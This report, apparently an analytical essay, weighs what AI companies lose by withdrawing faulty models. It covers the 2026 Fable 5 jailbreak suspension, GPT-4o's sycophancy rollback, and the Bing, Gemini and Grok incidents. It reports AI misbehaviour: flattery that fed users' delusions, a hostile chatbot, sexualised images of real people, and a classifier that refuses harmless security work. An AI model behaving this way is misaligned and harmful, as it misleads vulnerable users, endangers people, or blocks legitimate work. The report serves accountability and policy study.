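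App rankings reflect current downloads, so they are weak evidence that people have stopped using another app. Most people who wanted ChatGPT already had it, so Claude could overtake it in the rankings with a brief surge of new users. Downloading Claude is free, and people can do it without deleting ChatGPT.

Data on active users show a smaller effect on OpenAI. Daniel McCarthy, a marketing researcher at the University of Maryland, said that millions of people had moved towards Claude but that OpenAI's active users were "basically flat" immediately afterwards (Robert H. Smith School of Business, *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn’t Zero-Sum*, 2026). So either many of the new Claude users also kept ChatGPT, or other people replaced those who left. McCarthy and colleagues had found a similar pattern in mobile app data from May 2023 to December 2025, when every major launch coincided with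 growth across the market.

ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users fell from more than 50% at the start of the year to 46.4% on 31 May, according to estimates from the research firm Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Reportedly Has Less Than Half of the AI Assistant Market* (Pearl, 2026). The boycott probably explains little of this decline. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reports that ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users and that many consumers were choosing Gemini. The campaign, by contrast, had mainly benefited Claude. It was still asking people to delete ChatGPT in June, by which time it was also objecting to OpenAI's growing power, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

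OpenAI had less reason to worry about professional users. By its count, weekly users of Codex, its coding tool, had more than tripled to 1.6 million since a new model came out in early February. Kahn notes that it was unclear whether OpenAI had lost any developers to the boycott.

The ChatGPT boycott is an imperfect guide to how users would respond to a withdrawal. ChatGPT kept working, so only people with strong feelings had a reason to leave, whereas a withdrawal displaces every user. But the boycott gave people a moral reason to stay away, while a company that pauses a model for safety might earn some goodwill.

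### What holds customers in place

Consumers who switch assistants lose their stored history. An assistant that remembers past conversations, preferences and uploaded files can give more useful answers, and Taboga notes that this personalisation does not transfer easily to another company. The loss is trivial for a single question about a recipe, which is why so many people use two assistants, but it could be large for someone who has discussed the same illness or business with ChatGPT for a year. History also gives users a reason to return after a pause, provided the company has kept it. This reason weakens the longer the pause lasts, because the user builds up a new history with a rival.

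Developers who switch AI assistants have to rebuild their tools. They have connected coding agents such as Claude Code or Codex to their company's code, given them passwords and permissions, and written prompts and tests that suit how one model behaves. Developers who buy through OpenRouter avoid some of this work, but those who have built an application directly on one company's API do not. Ticong points out that such an application switches automatically only if someone has set up a substitute in advance.

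Large firms face the same technical work and also need a supplier they can trust. Banks, hospitals and public bodies want records of how a supplier handles their data, the right to audit it, and someone to hold legally responsible when things go wrong. Approving a new supplier can therefore take longer than the pause. But some firms have approved several suppliers, and those that buy Claude through a competitor's marketplace have already approved that competitor.

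Firms do switch when the gain is large enough. Taboga cites a report that the startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars. Kahn reports that among companies using Ramp's expense software, Anthropic's share of spending on AI chatbots rose from just over 10% to more than 60% in the year to February 2026, while OpenAI's fell from almost 90% to about 35%. Nearly all of this shift happened before the Pentagon contract. It does not prove that customers left OpenAI, because OpenAI's sales to these companies would still have almost doubled if their total spending on chatbots had grown fivefold. But it shows that business customers can give most of their new spending to a different supplier within a year.

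A pause could permanently weaken firms' ties to their AI provider, even if every firm came back. A firm that used a long outage to set up a backup, test it and train its staff can easily use that backup again, so its switching costs would be lower in the next outage, price rise or contract negotiation.

Rivals also need enough computing capacity to serve users who switch. The Chinese company Moonshot AI paused new subscriptions after releasing its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because demand exceeded its capacity. Anthropic tightened its usage limits in spring 2026 for a similar reason, according to the Robert H. Smith School of Business. If ChatGPT went offline for a month, no competitor could be sure of serving a billion more people well, and some of them would return to ChatGPT because the alternatives were slow or full. Competitors could absorb a smaller company's users much more easily.

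### The likely loss from a pause of hours, days or weeks

The table gives rough estimates of permanent losses if a company took its whole service offline. They are judgements based on the evidence above, not measurements.

| Length of pause | Paying consumers | Developers | Large firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | Under 1% leave | Those with a backup move at once, and most return | Almost none leave |
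| Days | 1% to 4% leave | More of them divide their work between suppliers | Few leave, but many set up a backup |
| Weeks | 5% to 15% leave | Much of their new work goes to rivals | A few may move large contracts |

The estimate for an outage of a few hours is based mainly on Meta's outage, after which total use recovered. AI users can leave more easily than Facebook users, but a company would struggle to distinguish cancellations caused by a short outage from ordinary ones.

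For a pause of several days, the main uncertainty is how many multi-homers, the users who rely on several assistants, would never return. If these users, 43% of the total, are the most likely to leave, and between one in 40 and one in ten of them leave for good, the company loses about 1% to 4% of its customers. If the firm in the worked example paid for all the harm, it would stop being willing to withdraw the model once doing so lost it 3.3% of its customers, or about one multi-homer in 13. The plausible range therefore includes losses at which the firm would withdraw the model and losses at which it would not. A pause would also lead people to try rivals they had never used, which they might like. Zou found that 76% of Claude's users ranked it among the three assistants they trusted most, compared with 41% of people who knew of it but did not use it. Some of that gap must exist because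 people choose products they already trust.

Ordinary cancellations matter when a pause lasts several weeks. According to Lisa, the largest AI providers keep fewer than half their subscribers for a year, which means that on average at least 5% leave every four weeks. New subscribers normally replace them. A company that was offline for four weeks would gain no new subscribers, so it could end the pause with about 5% fewer even if the pause itself caused no cancellations. Some people who would have joined during the pause would join later, while some existing customers would switch to a rival and stay there. The upper figure of 15% is a guess, chosen to be well below the 35% of ChatGPT subscribers who said they would leave over a permanent price rise.

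If the firm in the worked example lost 10% of its customers, it would lose $300 million in future profit instead of $60 million, and it would keep selling the model even if it had to pay for all the harm. But high turnover makes each customer worth less, because many of those lost would soon have cancelled anyway. A company that withdrew one model while offering an earlier version would probably lose far fewer customers than the figures in the table.

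Average switching rates matter less for companies that depend on a few large buyers, as Anthropic does, because losing one could outweigh losing thousands of individual subscribers.

None of these studies followed an AI company's customers through a pause of days or weeks, though the forced suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 came closer to that than an outage or a boycott does. AI companies could use their own records to narrow the range considerably, by counting the regular users who were active just before each past outage and had not returned a month later.

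## The forced suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

A US government order led Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it sold to the public, offline for 18 days in June 2026. No other episode comes as close to an experiment in withdrawing a leading commercial model. Because nobody can observe what Anthropic would have sold if Fable 5 had stayed available, the best available test is to compare its actual sales with earlier forecasts and with its rivals' sales.

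### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The two share an underlying model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations that defend software. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had safety classifiers to block dangerous hacking requests.

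On Thursday 11 June Amazon told US officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Amazon competes with Anthropic but is also a major investor in it, so it stood to lose as well as gain from the report.

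One official told Axios that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to remove both models, without explaining the threat. That evening the Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to the models, including those living in the United States and those on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the government had never before used export controls to halt access to an AI model already in wide public use.

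The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### The dispute over seriousness

On the day of the order, Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the finding was minor. It said the method had revealed a few simple software flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find. It objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow finding, and warned that the same standard would stop every leading developer from releasing models.

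Its later account added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested eight other models on that task, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could do it.

The government worried that if Amazon's researchers could get past the safeguards within days, foreign adversaries might too. Only the safeguards kept users of the public product from accessing the abilities of Mythos. Nolan cites a Semafor report that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of already using the method, though Semafor could not establish what evidence the officials had. Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

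Anthropic's tests did not fully answer the government's concern. They showed that what Amazon's researchers had extracted was harmless, but a more determined attacker might have used the same method to extract more. Whether that was likely depended on how much the method could get past Anthropic's classifiers. Anthropic had deliberately set them to block many harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, and it said the method let only these harmless requests through. Testers had also spent thousands of hours without finding a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of hacking.

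Most of the outside experts who spoke publicly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report and said the researchers had asked for the kind of help that defenders need every day. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter against the restrictions, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* notes that the government did not restrict OpenAI's Daybreak, which offered similar abilities.

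These experts had no stake in Anthropic's revenue, but many of them use such models in their work, and Anthropic gave Moussouris the report. The best evidence may come from the government's own testers, researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says they tested the safeguards from before and after the suspension and found both extraordinarily strong. If so, the original finding was probably minor, although officials did not have that evidence on the Friday afternoon.

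### Whether Anthropic refused to act

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic initially held that this was "not a real issue" (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the matter. By all these accounts, Anthropic did not withdraw the model until the order arrived.

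Anthropic had commercial reasons to resist. It had launched Fable 5 three days earlier and was preparing a stock market listing. No public document shows that these reasons influenced Amodei, and a company that sincerely thought the finding trivial would have resisted too. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that there was no real jailbreak, but that Anthropic should still have taken the model down when asked, because a government claiming an emergency deserves some deference.

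### Four criteria for rating a jailbreak

Anthropic blamed part of the dispute on the lack of an agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale based on four criteria. The table applies those criteria to the Amazon finding, using the public accounts.

| Criterion | What raises the score | The Amazon finding |
|---|---|---|
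| Capability gain | The method gives users abilities that existing tools lack | Low, since weaker models could do the same |
| Breadth | One method works for many kinds of attack | Low, by Anthropic's account |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the method into an attack takes little skill or effort | Disputed: Moussouris describes a manual process with several steps, Mowshowitz a simple request |
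| Discoverability | Other people can easily find the method | Possibly high, if the request was simple |

ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* lists severity levels from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). A jailbreak that is easy to find but gives attackers nothing new should rate low overall, so how the four scores are combined matters as much as the scores.

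Without an agreed scale of danger, anyone who wants to withdraw a model has to show that it is dangerous enough, but nobody has settled what "enough" means. Delay favors the company, which can dispute each piece of evidence and keep selling the model in the meantime. O'Brien and colleagues recommended setting thresholds in advance partly for this reason. After the government's order, delay worked against Anthropic, because Fable 5 was offline by default and the company could not point to any standard that would entitle it to put the model back.

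The proposed scale would not necessarily make withdrawals more likely. Anthropic promised to begin temporary countermeasures as soon as it confirmed that a jailbreak was in the most severe category, such as one that attackers were already using to devastate power grids or banks. Its announcement set no score at which it would withdraw a model. The companies drafting the scale sell AI models, so they share an interest in high thresholds, although each could benefit from a strict rating of a rival's fault.

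### A classifier that refuses more harmless requests

Anthropic patched the fault by training a new safety classifier, which the company reported blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

The 99% figure applies only to the jailbreak method in Amazon's report. If each attempt with that method had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic said the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, and it also monitors for patterns of misuse.

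Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but gave no rate. Because attackers are rare, even a low rate could affect many programmers for each attacker stopped. If one coding request in 10,000 is an attempt at misuse, and the classifier wrongly blocks an extra 1% of the harmless ones, it would refuse about 100 more harmless requests for every such attempt.

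Users had found Fable 5 too cautious even before the repair. The open letter said its refusals of basic defensive work were a joke among security professionals on launch day. Anthropic made the model less useful to fix a problem it considered minor. A patch can be a poor response to a false alarm, even though it costs the company much less than a withdrawal.

### Sales during and after the suspension

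Anthropic offered refunds to subscribers until 20 June. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), reported that many people who had paid $220 for a plan could get only half their money back, and that most users would have preferred the model to a refund.

The refunds did not noticeably damage Anthropic's results. Before the suspension, the company expected second-quarter revenue of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. It reported more than $11.5 billion (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter*). Annualised revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July. Hammond (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, reports that growth suffered in June, largely because of the suspension, and then recovered.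 Sales might have beaten the forecast by more if Fable 5 had stayed available.

By a rough estimate, the suspension directly cost Anthropic about $15 million a day in revenue, or $260 million in all, which is roughly 2% of the quarter's revenue. Anthropic was earning about $130 million a day in May, and Ramp Economics Lab's *Cracks in the AI thesis* reports that Fable 5 later took 11.4% of businesses' spending on Anthropic's models. The estimate assumes that Fable 5 would have taken the same share in June and that its users bought nothing else from Anthropic instead. The true loss was probably smaller, because customers could use other Claude models, though curiosity about a new model might have brought in extra sales at first. By the same estimate, pausing Fable 5 for three days while experts examined Amazon's report would have cost about $45 million.

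Ramp's card and invoice records show which companies more than 70,000 US businesses paid each month. The May figures come from Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026), the June figures from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, the July figures from *Cracks in the AI thesis*, and the August figures from Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*.

| Month in 2026 | Businesses paying Anthropic | Businesses paying OpenAI | Events |
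|---|---|---|---|
| May | 41.0% (up 2.5 points) | 39.5% | Before the launch of Fable 5 |
| June | 42.4% (up 1.4 points) | 39.5% | Fable 5 offline from the 12th |
| July | 43.5% (up 1.1 points) | 39.7% | Fable 5 returns; OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 |
| August | 43.8% (up 0.3 points) | 39.8% | Both companies cut prices |

Anthropic gained business customers in the month of the suspension, while OpenAI did not. Anthropic's gains were smaller than in May, but they kept shrinking after Fable 5 came back, so the suspension is unlikely to be the main reason for the slowdown. The table does not show whether existing customers spent less, because a business that halved its spending on Claude would still count as a customer.

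Investors may have cared more about the risk of another suspension order than about the lost sales. The forecasting firm FutureSearch estimated Anthropic's value 90 days after listing. Its central estimate stayed near $1.1 trillion throughout, while its pessimistic estimate recovered from about $627 billion during the suspension towards $720 billion afterwards. These figures are one firm's judgements, not market prices.

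### Price, usage limits and rival launches

Fable 5 sold less well than expected after its return, and OpenAI gained ground. OpenAI's quarterly sales growth had slowed to 18% by the time it reported results in August, according to Semafor's *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (2026), although its sales should have risen in June if the suspension had driven customers to it. Hammond reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue then jumped 35% between the start of the third quarter and late August, after it launched GPT-5.6. Customers could use Fable 5 again by then, so OpenAI seems to have won more business by releasing a strong product than it did from the absence of Anthropic's best model.

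Price probably explains most of Fable 5's weak sales. It cost about twice as much as OpenAI's flagship, GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 made up 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Hammond reports that Anthropic's Opus 5, a smaller and cheaper model launched in late July, soon overtook Fable 5 in business spending. Analysts and investors told Hammond that worry about further government limits mattered less than price and performance. Some of them had invested in Anthropic and might prefer that explanation, but Ramp also found that businesses were making cheaper models the default for their staff.

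When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic let subscribers spend up to half of their weekly allowance on it and planned to charge separately for it after 7 July. Its original reason was uncertainty about demand and its own computing capacity. It then postponed the change more than once. On 12 July Willison (2026) attributed the latest postponement to competition from GPT-5.6 Sol, for which OpenAI was loosening its own limits, and wrote that uncertainty about access to Fable 5 was helping OpenAI gain users. That uncertainty concerned subscription plans, so it cannot explain much of the weak demand among businesses that paid by the token.

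Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their Fable 5 data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. Hammond reports that Ara Kharazian, Ramp's chief economist, blamed some of the weak demand on data retention rules imposed by the Trump administration, but Anthropic had described the 30-day rule as its own policy on the day of the suspension. Any demand lost to the rule therefore resulted from Anthropic's safety measures, not from the suspension. The new classifier was a lasting effect of the episode and may have put off programmers, but no published figures separate its effect from that of the filters they were already complaining about.

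Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45%, to a similar mix of causes, including Fable 5's data rules, disappointing versions of Opus and stronger competitors. Anthropic attributed about $600 million of revenue reductions between the second and third quarters to new model prices and contractual discounts, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). This amount is more than twice the estimate above for the whole suspension.

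### How a voluntary withdrawal would differ

Because the government ordered the suspension, Anthropic could comply while insisting that its model was safe. It avoided the admission of fault that, in Ben-Shahar's model of recalls, deters companies from withdrawing products voluntarily. The order did harm in another way, because politicians in France and Britain cited it as a reason not to depend on American AI.

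The problem was also misuse, which required people to defeat the safeguards on purpose. It gave ordinary customers no reason to leave, and many were impatient to have the model back. By contrast, a model that deceived its users or deleted their files might lose customers whether or not the company withdrew it.

Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, too little time for many businesses to build products around it. The small loss therefore shows that withdrawing a new model costs a company little when it also sells a good substitute. An order covering Opus 4.8, on which businesses spent far more in July, would have interrupted work that customers already depended on.

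## OpenAI's handling of sycophancy in GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model much more prone to *sycophancy*, the habit of flattering and agreeing with users. Unlike Anthropic with Fable 5, OpenAI had to decide for itself what to do about the fault, which appeared in everyday conversations. It removed the update within days, but the version it restored was also sycophantic, and GPT-4o remained the default model until August.

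OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, gives the company's own account. It is most reliable where it admits mistakes, since OpenAI had no reason to invent them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. It also describes what staff told one another before the release and how closely managers watched whether users came back.

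### How users' approval shaped the model

After the initial training on text, OpenAI trains a model on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses and OpenAI scores them with several *reward signals*. Further training then makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover things like accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer.

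The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes approve of an answer because it agrees with them, so the signal rewarded agreement as well as usefulness. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately.

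In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with people who tire of flattery. It would do less for someone the chatbot had convinced he was a genius, because he might stay satisfied for months.

### Testers against metrics

By April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Engineers made many candidate versions of the GPT-4o update and chose a handful that scored well for intelligence and safety. They then ran an A/B test, giving different versions to different users and comparing the results. A version known internally as HH did best. Users preferred its answers and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to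 it daily.

OpenAI also asked its own experts to talk to each new version, in what it called a "vibe check". A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the reporters that HH had felt off to the team. The model was too eager to prolong conversations and praised users extravagantly.

The two accounts differ on how specific this warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy in HH. If the employees are right, the company had a clearer warning than it later admitted, although the people who approved the launch may not have read the channel. The accounts agree on why OpenAI went ahead. The company wrote that it weighed the testers' unease against good test results,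 launched because users liked the model, and made "the wrong call".

An A/B test was a poor way to catch sycophancy, because users tend to enjoy flattery. It could also miss serious harm to a few people. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. At that rate, if it had tested HH on 100,000 people and the existing version on another 100,000, each group would have included about 70 people with such signs. If HH had raised that number by a tenth, to about 77, chance alone would often produce a larger gap. Across the 500 million people who then used ChatGPT each week, the same increase would have affected 35,000 people. Yet the same test would easily have detected a rise from 50% to 51% in the share of users who came back.

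Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's investigators searched conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for distress or self-harm. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked how its models answered questions about suicide and health. It had no launch test for sycophancy, even though it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time and Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

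### The rollback to the March version

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on Friday 25 April 2025. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users immediately complained. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential.

By Sunday the company had decided to remove the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. HH had therefore been the default for about four days.

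Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to GG, a version released in late March that was also sycophantic. Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. According to the reporters, OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. They do not say who gave them this reason, so it is less certain than GG's sycophancy, which Altman acknowledged publicly. In two statements, OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, which was true compared with HH, but did not mention that it shared the problem.

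OpenAI could remove HH at little commercial cost, because users disliked it and keeping it might have driven them away. Few people complained about GG, and some enjoyed it. Going back to a version before GG would have removed useful improvements for everyone, including people who used ChatGPT only for homework or programming. If GG's flattery was merely irritating, keeping GG while working on a better fix was reasonable.

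OpenAI had reasons to suspect that the flattery was worse than irritating. In March, Altman and other executives had received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. On 2 May, OpenAI wrote that sycophancy could raise concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance. In a study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which followed 981 people for a month, OpenAI had found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more, so the study does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, but it does show why the number of returning users was a bad measure of whether an update was good for them.

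OpenAI could have made an older version the default and left GG available to people who chose it for technical work. This would have required running an extra version, and the choice would have confused some users, but it would have kept GG away from most people who came to ChatGPT to talk about their lives.

In OpenAI's defence, it acted far faster than the carmakers and Boeing did. It also published its mistakes within a week, including the fact that it had overridden its own testers, and promised several changes to its launch process:

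- It would treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try an update before its general release.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These commitments were substantial, but they applied only to future launches. GG was already in service, so a rule against launching sycophantic models did not apply to it.

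### Mental health crises and GPT-5

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. ChatGPT told an accountant in New York that he was living in a computer simulation, and a recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a mathematical formula that would break the internet. The update that OpenAI removed was in use too briefly to explain more than a few of these cases. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March 2025 and killed himself in April.

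The cases do not show how often GPT-4o caused a crisis. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and some would have become ill without it. Altman said serious problems affected a very small percentage of users in fragile mental states. Mental health professionals told the Times that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5% to 15% of people are prone to delusional thinking. Both could be right, since people prone to delusions may never have one.

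In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusions. Outside tests support the company's claim that GPT-5 was safer. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and psychiatrists at Stanford University found that it was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT researchers also found that it did markedly better in simulated crises.

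GPT-5 was therefore a real fix, but it came more than three months after the rollback. Some users complained that it was colder and that they had lost a friend. OpenAI later retired GPT-4o despite objections from people attached to it. In mid-October Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems and could relax some restrictions. Customers could now choose a friendlier personality for ChatGPT, and OpenAI planned to let adults have erotic conversations with it.

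### The October memo and commercial pressure

That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. He wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries attribute its contents to four employees who could see the company's Slack messages.

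The memo is direct evidence that a senior manager saw the safer model's weaker appeal as a competitive problem. It is weaker evidence about April, since it came six months later. It also does not show that OpenAI undid its safety work to attract users, because a company can attract them with better search or faster answers. OpenAI said an October update had improved the model's ability to recognise distress. It described its aim as "healthy engagement" and said it tracked whether people returned because that showed ChatGPT was useful to them.

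A daily-user target counts people who return because ChatGPT is useful the same way as people who have become dependent on it, so a manager who has to meet the target gains from both. OpenAI could tell the two groups apart only by also measuring how users were doing, which it began to do more seriously after the spring.

There is no record of anyone at OpenAI comparing the revenue from GPT-4o with the harm it did. The documented motive in April was to keep a product that users liked and that scored well on useful tasks. Revenue mattered indirectly, because a company that hopes to sell subscriptions needs users to keep coming back. Unlike Takata's staff, who falsified data to make sales, OpenAI's managers only had to trust their usual measures of success, on which the sycophantic model did well.

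The earlier worked example left out a commercial cost by assuming that customers would value a repaired model as much as before. Some users liked GPT-4o because of its sycophancy, so the repair made the product permanently less attractive to them, and pressure to bring back some of the old behaviour continued afterwards.

### Lawsuits up to December 2026

Raine's parents sued OpenAI and Altman in August 2025. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims of defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and alleges that ChatGPT coached their son in planning his suicide. OpenAI denies responsibility. According to Malik's *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, the company argues that their son misused the chatbot, broke its terms of service and ignored its repeated suggestions to seek help. After the family sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade"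 in long conversations.

In December 2025 another suit alleged that GPT-4o contributed to a murder-suicide in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) counted seven further suits, besides the Raines', over suicides and delusions. In February 2026 a San Francisco court grouped twelve cases under one judge, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By December there were 33, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate wrongful death suit over two deaths (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

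Some of the newer suits concern events after GPT-4o was no longer the default. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several plaintiffs, filed three suits in October. In one, a Lebanese father alleges that ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son into dark philosophical conversations before the boy's suicide in April 2026. GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default eight months earlier, so if the allegation is true, changing the model did not remove the danger. A couple also allege that ChatGPT drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's epilepsy medicine before her death (Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). Their complaint concerns medical advice rather than flattery.

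On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight states, including Arizona, Iowa and Kansas, also sued OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) note in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that many of the accusations resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta. The states filed separately but used the same lawyers and much of the same wording, so the eight complaints are not independent findings against the company.

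Deaths and the publicity about them are a likelier cause of the growth in lawsuits than OpenAI's admission of fault in May 2025, although Ben-Shahar's model predicts more lawsuits after a company admits a fault. The admission concerned an update that lasted four days, while most of the early suits concern longer use of GPT-4o. Plaintiffs can still use the admission to argue that OpenAI knew flattery could be harmful.

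The San Francisco families argue that ChatGPT is a defectively designed product, while OpenAI argues that it is a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it took reasonable care, but a customer harmed by a service usually has to prove that the provider was careless. If the court accepts OpenAI's argument, fewer victims are likely to win, and an AI company in the same position would have less financial reason to remove a fault that its users enjoy.

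## Other company responses to misbehaving models

OpenAI took about four days to remove the GPT-4o update that users disliked, but more than three months to replace the milder version that some users enjoyed. In other cases, companies similarly restricted a feature within days when its faults embarrassed them in front of their own users. They were slower when users wanted what the feature produced, or when it harmed outsiders who might not know which company to blame.

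### Bing's chatbot and Gemini's pictures of people

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group of users on 7 February 2023. In long conversations it could turn hostile or declare its love, and on 16 February the New York Times published a transcript in which it urged the columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife. The next day, Microsoft limited users to five questions per conversation and 50 per day. It loosened the limits four days later and kept the chatbot in service throughout. A user of a trial version had complained of rude answers on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022, but the company could not have judged from one complaint how common the problem was.

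In February 2024, Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers of the Second World War when users asked for historical images. Google had tuned the model to show a variety of people but had not excluded cases where variety was plainly wrong. Complaints spread around 20 February. On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating any pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. It published an explanation the next day.

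A Google executive expected the feature back within weeks, but it was gone for six months while rivals offered something similar. It returned in late August, to paying subscribers first. The rest of Gemini stayed available, so the pause cost Google far less than withdrawing the model would have. Alphabet's shares fell more than 4% the following Monday, though investors may have been reacting more to the embarrassment than to the pause.

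### Grok's sexualised pictures of real people

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, which also owns the social network X. In late December 2025, X gave its users a button for editing any posted picture with Grok. Many used it to undress women in photographs without the women's consent, and some of the pictures showed children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about 3 million sexualised pictures in 11 days, of which about 23,000 appeared to show children. The group did not examine users' requests, so its total may include pictures that people made of themselves.

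On 2 January 2026, Grok's account on X posted that xAI had found lapses in its safeguards and was urgently fixing them. Grok writes that account's replies automatically, so the post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew or were doing. A week later, X limited image generation through the account to paying subscribers, but non-subscribers could still edit images in Grok's separate app and on its website. The British prime minister's office objected that the restriction made creating unlawful images a premium service.

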